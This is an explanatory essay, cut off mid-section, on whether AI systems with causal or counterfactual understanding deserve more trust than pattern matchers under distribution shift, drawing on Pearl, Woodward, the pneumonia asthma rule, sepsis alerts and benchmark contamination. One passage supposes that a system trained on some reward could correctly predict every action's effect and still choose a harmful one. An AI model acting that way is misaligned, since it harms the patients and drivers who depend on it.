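# Why counterfactual understanding matters for trusting AI in novel situations

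## What it means to understand why, and the argument that this earns trust

Counterfactual understanding is the ability to explain why something happens and to say correctly what would happen if some condition were different. A mechanic has this kind of understanding of engines if she can say what a blocked fuel line would do to a car she has never worked on. People usually contrast counterfactual understanding with pattern matching, which means judging a case by its resemblance to earlier cases without representing what depends on what.

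Many people argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that understands why things happen deserves more trust than one that matches patterns, because it will make safer decisions in cases unlike those it learned from. The difference is like that between a pupil who understands a lesson and one who has memorised it. It matters because hospitals, courts and carmakers use AI in decisions where mistakes can do serious harm, and these systems keep encountering unfamiliar cases.

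### Two ways to predict a fall

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two systems that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed falls. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is distance, t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP returns the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION scores lower because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the falls in the table.

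LOOK-UP has the better score, but it would give wrong answers on the Moon. On Earth, g is about 9.81 metres per second squared, so a dense object falls 0.5 × 9.81 × 2² = 19.6 m in two seconds, which matches the table's entry. On the Moon, g is 1.62, so the object falls 0.5 × 1.62 × 2² = 3.2 m, but LOOK-UP still returns 19.6 m. The table has a column for time and none for gravity, so a change in gravity cannot change its output, and nothing marks this answer as worse than the ones that produced its 83% score.

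EQUATION gives the right answer for the Moon only if someone, or another part of the system, changes g. If a programmer has hard-coded g as 9.81, EQUATION returns 19.6 m for the Moon as well.

The formula also ignores air resistance, which no value of g can correct. It predicts that a feather and a hammer fall at the same rate, and that a skydiver keeps gaining speed, whereas a real skydiver stops accelerating once drag balances her weight. It even predicts that a cork dropped into a swimming pool will fall 19.6 m in two seconds, though the cork floats. The Moon happens to be an easy test for EQUATION because moving there changes g, the one physical quantity the formula represents, and removes the air it leaves out. The example therefore supports the claim that a system that represents a dependence can follow changes in the quantities it represents, which is narrower than the claim that understanding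 copes with novelty. When something else changes, the system may do no better than a table.

### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward offers one influential reason for saying that EQUATION captures something about falling and LOOK-UP does not. People often describe understanding as "seeing" or "grasping" how things fit together. Chen and colleagues report that Woodward takes these metaphors to mean an ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?", and so to anticipate how changing one part of a system will or will not alter the others.

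Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that an explanation needs a generalisation that relates the outcome to other variables and still holds when someone intervenes to change those variables. Their example is a plant whose height follows Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the water it receives, X₂ is the fertiliser, and U is unknown sources of error. Over some range, this equation correctly gives the extra height that extra water would have produced. They think that is enough to make it explanatory, if only barely, even though it isn't a law of nature and breaks down if a gardener pours a huge amount of water on the plant on the last day of the season.

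An explanation is deeper, then, the more changes its generalisation survives. Galileo's law of fall, h = 4.9t², fails on Mars, and it fails on Earth for a drop from a height that is large compared with the planet's radius. Newton's laws cover both cases because they include the planet's mass M and radius R as variables. In modern notation, gravity at the surface is g = GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, which gives 1.62 m/s² for the Moon. An equation with g fixed at 9.81 is Galileo's law, while one that calculates g from M and R is much closer to Newton's and can be applied to a new planet using only its mass and radius, without being given its gravity.

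Deeper understanding can come with lower accuracy under familiar conditions, as the two test scores show. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that in biology and the social sciences, rough generalisations drawn directly from observation are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories of the same subject. If that is right, a high score under familiar conditions is weak evidence about which system to use in unfamiliar ones, because the shallower system may well score higher.

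Most philosophers also hold that understanding comes in degrees. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) builds a formal logic with numbered levels of understanding, and uses a stock example to separate understanding from mere knowledge. A child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the house burned, but cannot explain how wiring starts a fire. The child also has no basis for answering Woodward's question, which here is whether the house would have burned if a circuit breaker had cut the current.

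Not everyone accepts that answering what-if questions is enough for understanding why something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers interventionist accounts like Woodward's alongside rivals that require something more or something different. Philosophers who tie explanation to mechanisms observe that a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how it works. The trial answers a what-if question about giving the drug to patients like those enrolled, but it gives little help with a patient whose kidneys work differently, which is the sort of question that arises in a new situation. For purposes of trust, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because knowledge of mechanism is useful largely for answering what-if questions that an input-output rule alone cannot answer.

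### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Taking aspirin for a headache can illustrate all three.

Seeing means using one observation to infer another. For example, we might look at how often people with headaches recover among those who took aspirin. Suppose records of 200 headaches look like this, with invented numbers.

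| Recovered within two hours | Took aspirin | Took nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mild headaches | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Severe headaches | 40 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| All headaches | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Overall, people in the records who took aspirin recovered less often. A system that learns to predict recovery only from whether someone took aspirin will associate taking it with a lower chance of recovery, which is a sound basis for predicting the next entry in the same records.

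Doing concerns what happens if someone acts: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away? An intervention is a change made to one part of a system from outside, and Pearl writes it do(X = x). To get from the records to the effect of an intervention takes a causal model, meaning a representation of which quantities influence which others, from which one can work out the effects of changes. Here the model says that severity influences both who reaches for the aspirin and who recovers, and that aspirin influences recovery. Given that model, the right calculation takes the recovery rate within each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is:

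P(recovery | do(aspirin)) = Σ P(recovery | aspirin, severity) × P(severity) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same sum for taking nothing gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. So aspirin helps, but the people who take it do worse because they had the bad headaches.

This answer does not follow from the numbers in the table alone. If the two rows recorded an after-effect of the pill instead of the severity of the headache beforehand, and nothing else confounded the comparison, the bottom row would give the effect of aspirin correctly and the advice would reverse. Pearl points out that the data can neither confirm nor refute a model of this shape, and that the answer rests on the model's assumptions. Counterfactual understanding therefore takes more than having a causal model. It requires correct answers, so the model must be correct in the respects that affect them.

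Imagining looks back at a particular case. If Mary had a severe headache, took aspirin and recovered, we can ask whether she would have recovered without it. The answer is a strict counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different, given what did happen. Even perfect knowledge of the effects of interventions may not settle it. Suppose 50 of every 100 people like Mary recover with aspirin, and 30 of every 100 recover without it. At most 30 of those 50 would have recovered anyway, so aspirin made the difference for at least 20 of them, or 40%. The share could be as high as 100% if aspirin would have kept ill everyone who recovers without it. No trial can determine the share, because nobody can both give Mary the pill and withhold it. With the added assumption about mechanism that aspirin never prevents a recovery, the share is exactly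 40%. This is why *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) ranks strict counterfactuals as the hardest questions. They compare the observed world with a hypothetical one, and in Pearl's framework only a fully specified causal model connects the two.

In ordinary usage, "counterfactual" covers both doing and imagining, and counterfactual understanding includes both. The difference still matters in practice. Choosing a treatment for the next patient is a question about doing, while deciding whether a treatment harmed the last patient requires imagining what would have happened without it.

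Pearl concluded from this scheme that systems that only fit observed data stay at the level of seeing, however large they grow. In 2018 he wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. Language models now routinely answer questions of that form, so his remark about machines is out of date, but the ranking of questions is still current. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates it unchanged, placing learning from a fixed set of examples at the level of seeing, and problems in which a learner tries out options and observes the results at the level of doing.

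### What a system contains and what it can do

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree about which of them better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark holds that performance is at least part of understanding, and prefers LOOK-UP for its 83% score. Dr Decode holds that a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how falls come about.

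Dr Decode has a model-based account of understanding, on which understanding consists in a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. EQUATION, unlike LOOK-UP, contains an explicit relation between time and distance. Such accounts are hard to apply because methods for reading representations out of a neural network work under limited conditions and can mislead. They also face a problem in principle, because a representation that never affects behaviour seems to contribute little to understanding. Few people would say that a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplies it, even if a brain scan showed that her neurons encode it.

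Ability-based accounts avoid that problem by defining understanding in terms of what a system can do. They are compatible with rejecting Dr Benchmark's view, because the relevant ability can be broader than performance on one test. If asked about a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION succeeds and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. Woodward's proposal also fits here, with answering what-if questions as the ability. Ability-based accounts have trouble with the step from a finite set of observed successes to a general ability. EQUATION may do well on every fall in a vacuum that anyone tries. That could show an understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, and more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two.

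The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about real systems. Chen and colleagues cite a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that could not exist. The network would count as understanding the city under an ability-based account with a narrow test, but not under a model-based account. For someone deciding whether to rely on such a system when a bridge closes, the impossible streets are more informative than the accurate predictions, because ordinary traffic provides little practice with detours.

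Most systems in use fall between a lookup table and a law of physics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, usually produces systems in this middle ground. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. In the limiting case of pure memorisation, the system compresses nothing, so its description of the world grows with the number of examples.

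Freeborn's clearest illustration is a small network that learns addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113 (so 110 + 5 gives 2). Freeborn trained it on 60% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered nearly every training pair correctly but kept failing on the others, as a look-up table would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to near perfect. An analysis showed that its outputs had become organised around the sum of the two numbers, which is what the rule depends on. So the same network can change from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION while its score on familiar cases hardly changes.

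That outcome depended on there being a simple rule to find and on a training method that penalised complicated solutions. Where these are missing, Freeborn expects "fractured understanding", in which a system captures real regularities through a patchwork of local pieces rather than a few principles that hold throughout. Such a system can do excellently on one range of cases and fail on cases just outside it. Much human understanding looks similar. Freeborn remarks that a physicist who easily catches balls by feel rather than calculation would probably miss one on the Moon.

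The verdict gives less reason for trust than it may seem to, because Freeborn deliberately sets causal understanding aside. Freeborn asks whether a network tracks patterns, not whether it represents what would happen under an intervention. A network could meet this standard on the headache records by accurately tracking the pattern that aspirin-takers recover less often.

### Understanding the world and understanding the system

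So far we have discussed what a system understands about falls, headaches or streets. Chen and colleagues also apply their framework to what users understand about the system. On an ability-based view, a person understands a machine when she can answer what-if questions about it, such as whether it would have refused this loan if the applicant had earned more.

Either of these two kinds of understanding can exist without the other. Anyone who opens LOOK-UP's table can see what it will return for every input, so its users can understand it completely, even though it captures nothing about gravity. A large neural network may represent its subject well even though its builders cannot explain how it reaches an answer.

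A user's understanding of the machine and the machine's understanding of the world can both support trust. A user who knows that LOOK-UP's entries come from falls on Earth can rely on it safely there because she knows not to use it on the Moon. According to the argument about counterfactual understanding, a system that has such understanding would remain reliable even where its users could not have foreseen what would change. Research on explainable AI mostly helps users understand the machine. Success at this does not show that the machine understands the world, because an explanation that a user finds clear and satisfying may describe a system that only matches patterns.

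### The argument in five steps

The case for trusting systems that understand why runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems have counterfactual understanding of a domain, and others only match patterns.
2. Systems with counterfactual understanding keep judging correctly when conditions change, where pattern matchers fail.
3. People can tell which systems are which.
4. A system that judges correctly acts accordingly.
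5. So in novel, high-stakes situations, systems with counterfactual understanding deserve more trust than pattern matchers.

Writers on the subject tend to argue for one or two of these steps and assume the rest. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) state the stakes most plainly. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, they argue that how well machines understand the world affects how far we can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases, care for the elderly and educate children. They contrast mental models based on statistical correlations with those based on causal mechanisms, and say the causal models let people make robust predictions, reason about what would have happened, and explain themselves to others. They consider brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, a key sign that a system lacks understanding.

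Mitchell and Krakauer's best evidence comes from a language model called BERT. Researchers tested whether it could pick which of two statements fits an argument, and it came close to human performance. They also found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove those clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. It had learned a correlation between words and correct answers that was a feature of the original test. BERT is small and old by present standards, and Mitchell and Krakauer's judgement that language models lacked the abilities they describe reflects the time when they made it. The case still shows that a model can score near human level by relying on correlations that disappear when the test changes.

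Pearl states the second step most directly. He argues that a machine trained in one environment cannot be expected to do well in another unless the changes are localised and identified, and that the problem of robustness "requires a causal model of the environment". Correlations alone do not show which mechanism a change has disturbed. A later theorem about agents that perform well across many changes gives this claim a mathematical form, though a causal model helps more with some kinds of change than with others. Freeborn warns that a system whose predictions hold only near its training data may fail catastrophically when used to make decisions in a new setting. Chen and colleagues add that real-world failures often arise when people mistake good performance on narrow tasks for understanding.

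Mitchell and Krakauer expect large statistical models to remain the better choice for problems that require an enormous amount of recorded knowledge and where performance is what counts. They expect humanlike understanding to do better where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong, which looks like the situation in a novel emergency. But plenty of high-stakes work, such as reading routine scans, looks much more like the first kind of problem, and the 83% system may be the right one to use there.

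The argument's opening premise needs revising because it divides systems into two classes, while a single one of Freeborn's networks can hold both memorised fragments and real regularities, and can understand one property of its subject but not another. A more defensible premise would say that a given system has counterfactual understanding of certain variables over a certain range of conditions. The argument then supports extra trust only when the novelty falls inside that range, as the Moon did for EQUATION and the cork did not.

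The two kinds of system are harder to tell apart in practice than in the toy example, where we could read the table and the formula. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that any test of a large model may contain correlations too subtle for its designers to notice, and that a system might exploit them to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. Exams written for people are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, and Chen and colleagues ask what follows from this. A law graduate's high mark is good evidence that she can handle a client whose problem was not on the exam, because in people the two abilities tend to go together. We have to find out whether they also go together in a machine, so trust based on the same inference may be misplaced.

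The step from judging to acting has received the least attention in this literature, perhaps because LOOK-UP and EQUATION only return a number. A system that drives a car or prescribes a drug acts on its judgement, and whatever its training rewarded influences how it acts. It could correctly predict the effect of every available action and still choose a harmful one.

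## What makes a situation novel

The second step of the argument is that systems with counterfactual understanding keep judging correctly when conditions change. Its plausibility depends on what changes. The Moon and the swimming pool were both unfamiliar to EQUATION, and it worked in only one of them. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for any difference between the conditions a system learned from and those people use it in. There are at least four kinds of shift, and a causal model helps with some much more than others.

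### A baker's notebook

A baker might record for years how long each size of loaf takes in her oven. Her notebook would work like LOOK-UP, the table of falls.

One week a hotel orders mostly large loaves, which used to be a small part of her trade. The mix of cases has changed, but the notebook still gives the right time for each size. It lets her down only if she has very few entries for large loaves, or if she wrote down one average time for all sizes. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe such changes by splitting the probability of meeting an input x with an outcome y into two factors:

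p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

A change in the mix of inputs alters how often each kind of input occurs, p(x), but not what to expect from a given input, p(y | x). Hupkes and colleagues consider this the easiest shift to handle without further training. A causal model adds little here, as long as the system records everything that matters.

That proviso is demanding. In the invented headache records, half the headaches were severe and 58% of the people who took aspirin recovered. Suppose only one headache in ten were severe, and people with each kind took aspirin at the same rate as before. Then 78% of aspirin-takers would recover, even though the drug's effect had not changed. To a system with no record of severity, aspirin would appear to have improved. So the same event can appear as a changed mix of cases or as a change in how causes produce their effects, depending on which variables the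 system records. A causal model helps to show which ones it needs.

Next the baker buys a fan oven, which bakes faster at the same setting. The loaves going in look the same, but every baking time in the notebook is now too long. The mechanism has changed, and so has p(y | x). A causal model helps if it represents how heat reaches the bread and if someone updates it to include the fan. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* describes the hospital equivalent, a change of procedure that leads to different outcomes for patients who look just like earlier ones when they arrive. The terminology can be confusing, because Hupkes and colleagues call this kind of change "label shift", a term other writers use for a change in how common each outcome is.

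Then she opens a branch in a mountain town, where thin air makes dough rise faster. Air pressure never varied in her old shop, so her notebook has no column for it. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, study a version of this problem with two laboratories. Lab A records patients' lifestyle, blood tests and diseases. Lab B records blood tests and genes, and wants to predict disease but has no data on it. For each blood result, Lab B's predictions should agree on average with Lab A's, but Guo and colleagues prove that a predictor can meet this requirement and still be arbitrarily far from the right one.

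Causal assumptions make part of the problem solvable. If lifestyle, blood result and genes are independent causes of the disease, and the remaining noise has a simple form, then Lab A's errors contain information about the genes it never measured. For example, if genes matter more in people with high blood readings, Lab A's errors will be larger for those people. Guo and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it still requires someone to know that genes are the missing cause.

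Finally, a customer asks for a soft crust instead of a crisp one. The recorded times are now wrong, even though the dough and oven are the same, because the baker only wrote down what produced crisp loaves. A system that copies past choices fails when the goal changes like this, but one that predicts the crust from time and temperature can search for a time that gives a soft crust.

Psychologists use changed goals to tell purposeful action from habit, which persists even when the reward loses its value. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink, then let them fill up on it before a test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on that drink than after filling up on a different flavour, so the drink's current value affected their pressing.

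Passing that test does not show that an animal or a machine can cope with a changed mechanism. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that distinguishes the two abilities. People learned two sequences of three items, each ending in a different reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or which third item followed which second one. Both swaps reverse which starting point is better. A learner that stores only how often each later item follows each starting point can handle swapped rewards by using the new values, but when the sequences change, its stored frequencies are out of date. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people also have difficulty with changed sequences.

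### Changes someone announces and changes nobody does

Hupkes and colleagues use the phrase "it doesn't run" to show how much it helps to tell a system what has changed. The phrase is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review, so a program that rates reviews from their words alone cannot be right about both. Adding the type of product to the input removes the conflict, and a program that has learned from both kinds of review may then face nothing new. A user does much the same thing by describing the circumstances to a language model.

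Often nobody notices that the situation has changed. In April 2020, after nurses reported too many alerts, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the trouble to Covid-19 changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a changed mechanism.

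Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first Covid case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues think this could explain the rise. If so, the program may have been right about many of the patients it flagged. They did not measure its accuracy, so the figures cannot show whether alerts rose because patients were sicker or because fever had come to indicate something different. A sicker ward needs more staff, while a change in what fever indicates calls for a different program.

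One common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to look for low confidence or unusual activity inside the system. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this cannot work reliably. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far their internal features lay from those of the training pictures. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

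A changed mechanism is even harder to detect because the inputs may look normal, so someone has to check the outputs. Even a known change may not matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that monitoring of hospital records found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, but did find shifts at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests changed. A causal model can help separate important changes from harmless ones, but someone still has to provide the information about what changed.

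### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

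The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Some invented numbers show why the rule was still dangerous.

| Patients | Care | Deaths per 100 | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | Usual care | 10 | Yes |
| Asthma | Intensive care | 5 | Yes |
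| Asthma | Sent home | 20 | No |

A system that learns from these records will associate asthma with half the risk of death. Its predictions will hold for next year's patients if doctors treat them as before. But if a hospital uses the system to decide whom to send home, starting with the lowest predicted risk, the asthma patients will go first, and 20 in every 100 will die instead of 5. The system learned P(death | asthma) = 0.05, which Pearl's scheme classes as seeing, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.20.

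In this story, the hospital has changed the link between asthma and intensive care, while the disease and the mix of patients have stayed the same. The hospital knows about the change, but the system has no input for that information. The real data set described 14,199 patients by 46 features, none of which recorded intensive care.

A simple causal model would have two paths from asthma to death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also prompts intensive care, which makes death less likely. Sending the patient home removes the second path and leaves the first, so under this model, following the advice would raise the risk of death. The figure of 20 can't be calculated from the model and the invented records, because the records contain no asthma patients whom doctors sent home. More records of the same kind would not help, so the figure has to come from another source, such as medical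 knowledge.

The doctors' explanation of the real pattern was a judgement. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought that asthma patients had "probably" gone straight to hospital or intensive care, and that these patients probably sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. If asthma patients do seek help sooner, some of their advantage would remain if hospital policy changed.

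The project caught the error because people could read the rule. Its neural networks predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers kept them out of the planned trial. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues found more such patterns when they trained a newer, readable model on the same data. It predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these other patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

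Errors like this don't always show up once a system is in use. The asthma rule's error probably would have, since deaths among the patients sent home would have contradicted its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where outcomes instead confirm the model's predictions. A clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for those a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

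Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 25% without. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and the survival gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 35. The additional deaths improve the model's measured performance, because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that high performance on past data, even data from other hospitals, does not guarantee that acting on a model's predictions will benefit patients.

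### When nobody can list what a system has seen

An input is *off-distribution* if it lies outside the range of conditions a system's training covered. Anyone with the data could check this for the pneumonia models. A language model learns from much of the written record, and nobody can list what that contains. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assume their test differs from the training data, sometimes because the developers have not released the data. For models that handle both pictures and text, *OODBench* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs "ill-defined".

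Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data doesn't guarantee that the questions are novel to the model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", problems that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming contest problems. These are minimum figures, because they searched only 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

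Such duplicates can also raise scores on problems that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model further) on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When duplicates made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, as they do in real training data, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 or 11 points. Scores on a related test stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned the patterns of MuSR more than it had learned to reason. The flat scores are weak evidence, because the model was close to guessing on the related test throughout.

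One response is to train a model on simple data whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on simple computer-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introduced mistakes into a chosen share of the words. The researchers could therefore be confident that the mistakes were new to the model. But this reveals little about a large model that has already seen every common misspelling.

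With large models, testers write new problems or alter familiar ones. A new problem can't have been in the training data word for word, but a similar one may have been. Altering a familiar problem so that its usual answer is wrong avoids this difficulty. For example, if one towel dries on a washing line in an hour, three towels also take an hour, because they dry side by side. If the tester adds that the line holds only one towel at a time, the answer becomes three hours, and a model that repeats the usual answer fails, however many versions of the puzzle it has seen. Because testers state the change in the problem, these tests show whether a model can use a new condition it is told about, but not whether it would have noticed the condition by itself.

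### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a way of putting the question that doesn't require a list of what the system has seen. They object that talk of generalising "out of distribution" leaves open which new distribution is meant and how much worse a system may do there. On their account, a claim of robustness has to name a target T that should stay stable, a modifier M that changes, a domain D of changes to consider, and a tolerance α. The target is robust if, for every change m in D,

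d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

where d measures how far the target moves.

In the invented pneumonia example, suppose the target is the gap between predicted and actual death rates among asthma patients, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. If twice as many asthma patients arrive and doctors treat them as before, the system predicts 5% and 5% die, so the gap stays at zero. If the hospital sends them home instead, the system still predicts 5% but 20% die, so the gap is 15 points. The system is therefore robust to a change in the mix of patients but not to a change in policy, and we can't say whether it is robust without specifying the change.

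This strict definition suits high-stakes uses because it counts every change in the domain equally. If a system fails disastrously in even one case, it is not robust, even if that case is so unlikely that it would barely affect an average. Freiesleben and Grote also point out that no system is robust to everything, since every system's performance drops under some conditions. This applies to systems with causal models too.

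The account works for language models because a tester who doesn't know what a model was trained on can still change one condition in a set of problems and measure how much accuracy changes. But someone has to choose the domain, and they can include only the changes they think of. For example, a hospital that tested its sepsis alert in 2019 would have had to think of a pandemic to include one in the test.

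## Why reliable behaviour under change requires a causal model

Testers can only test for changes they think of, so it would help to know what any system needs to cope with change in general. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems on this question. Their central result is that a decision-maker that does well across a wide enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, though it may be unable to explain that model. An example with two variables shows why.

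### One log, two factories

An hourly log in a factory records whether a lever on the control panel is up (X = 1) or down (X = 0), and whether a pump is running (Y = 1) or stopped (Y = 0). The lever is up half the time and the pump runs half the time. In 90% of the entries, either the lever is up and the pump is running, or the lever is down and the pump is stopped.

The log fits two arrangements. The lever may be an indicator moved by the pump (Y causes X) or a switch that controls the pump (X causes Y). Either way, someone who guesses the pump's state from the lever will be right 90% of the time. The two arrangements lead to different results only when somebody interferes.

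| How often the lever matches the pump | Lever is an indicator | Lever is a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 90% | 90% |
| Someone sets the lever at random | 50% | 90% |
| Someone starts and stops the pump at random | 90% | 50% |

Suppose a mechanic gains 1 point for opening the pump's casing while the pump is stopped and loses 3 for opening it while the pump is running. A visitor has been setting the lever at random and has left it down. If the lever is a switch, opening the casing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. If the lever is an indicator, opening the casing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average. So she should open the casing in the factory where the lever is a switch and leave it shut in the other, even though the two logs look the same. More log entries would not help her decide, because both arrangements would keep producing the same log.

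A little information from outside the log can distinguish an indicator from a switch. If the owner makes the pump run 80% of the time, an indicator will be up in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of entries, while a switch will still be up in 50%. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use a similar case to make the point that adapting a trained predictor to a new setting can involve a hidden problem of working out what causes what, and that the original training data may not be enough to solve it.

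### What observation leaves open

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which generalises the factory example. For almost any system of causes, complete knowledge at one of Pearl's three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

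For every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as a way of saying that correlation never implies causation without further assumptions.

A lack of correlation doesn't show that there is no causal effect, either. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. In one model that fits these data, the treatment does nothing. In another, a quarter of the patients would recover only if treated, but none of them receive the treatment, so treating everyone would raise recovery from a half to three quarters.

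The theorem limits what a system can learn from observations alone. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) uses information theory to show that, in the worst cases, training a system to predict observations need not enable it to predict the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that researchers can still often draw causal conclusions from observations if they add assumptions, such as a diagram of what influences what. The theorem also does not prevent a language model from answering what-if questions, because text includes the results of experiments and people's causal explanations as well as observations.

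None of this shows that a reliable decision-maker needs a causal model. The hierarchy theorem is about answering every causal question, and acting well may require much less. Deep learning systems also rely on many non-causal regularities, and Richens and Everitt accept that these might be enough for good decisions in many real tasks. They therefore set out to prove, without assuming anything about how a system learns, that causal knowledge is necessary.

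### How decisions give away a causal model

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, study agents, meaning people or systems that make decisions in pursuit of a goal. An agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision, and receives a score, or utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. Its policy is the rule that takes it from observations to decisions. Its regret, δ, is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy:

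δ = E[U] under the best policy − E[U] under the agent's policy

Here E[U] is the average utility. An agent satisfies a *regret bound* of δ if its regret is at most δ after every change in a given set.

The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Examples are fixing the lever in the up position and adding two degrees to every temperature. The changes also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent learns which intervention or mixture applies, but it can't practise under the new conditions.

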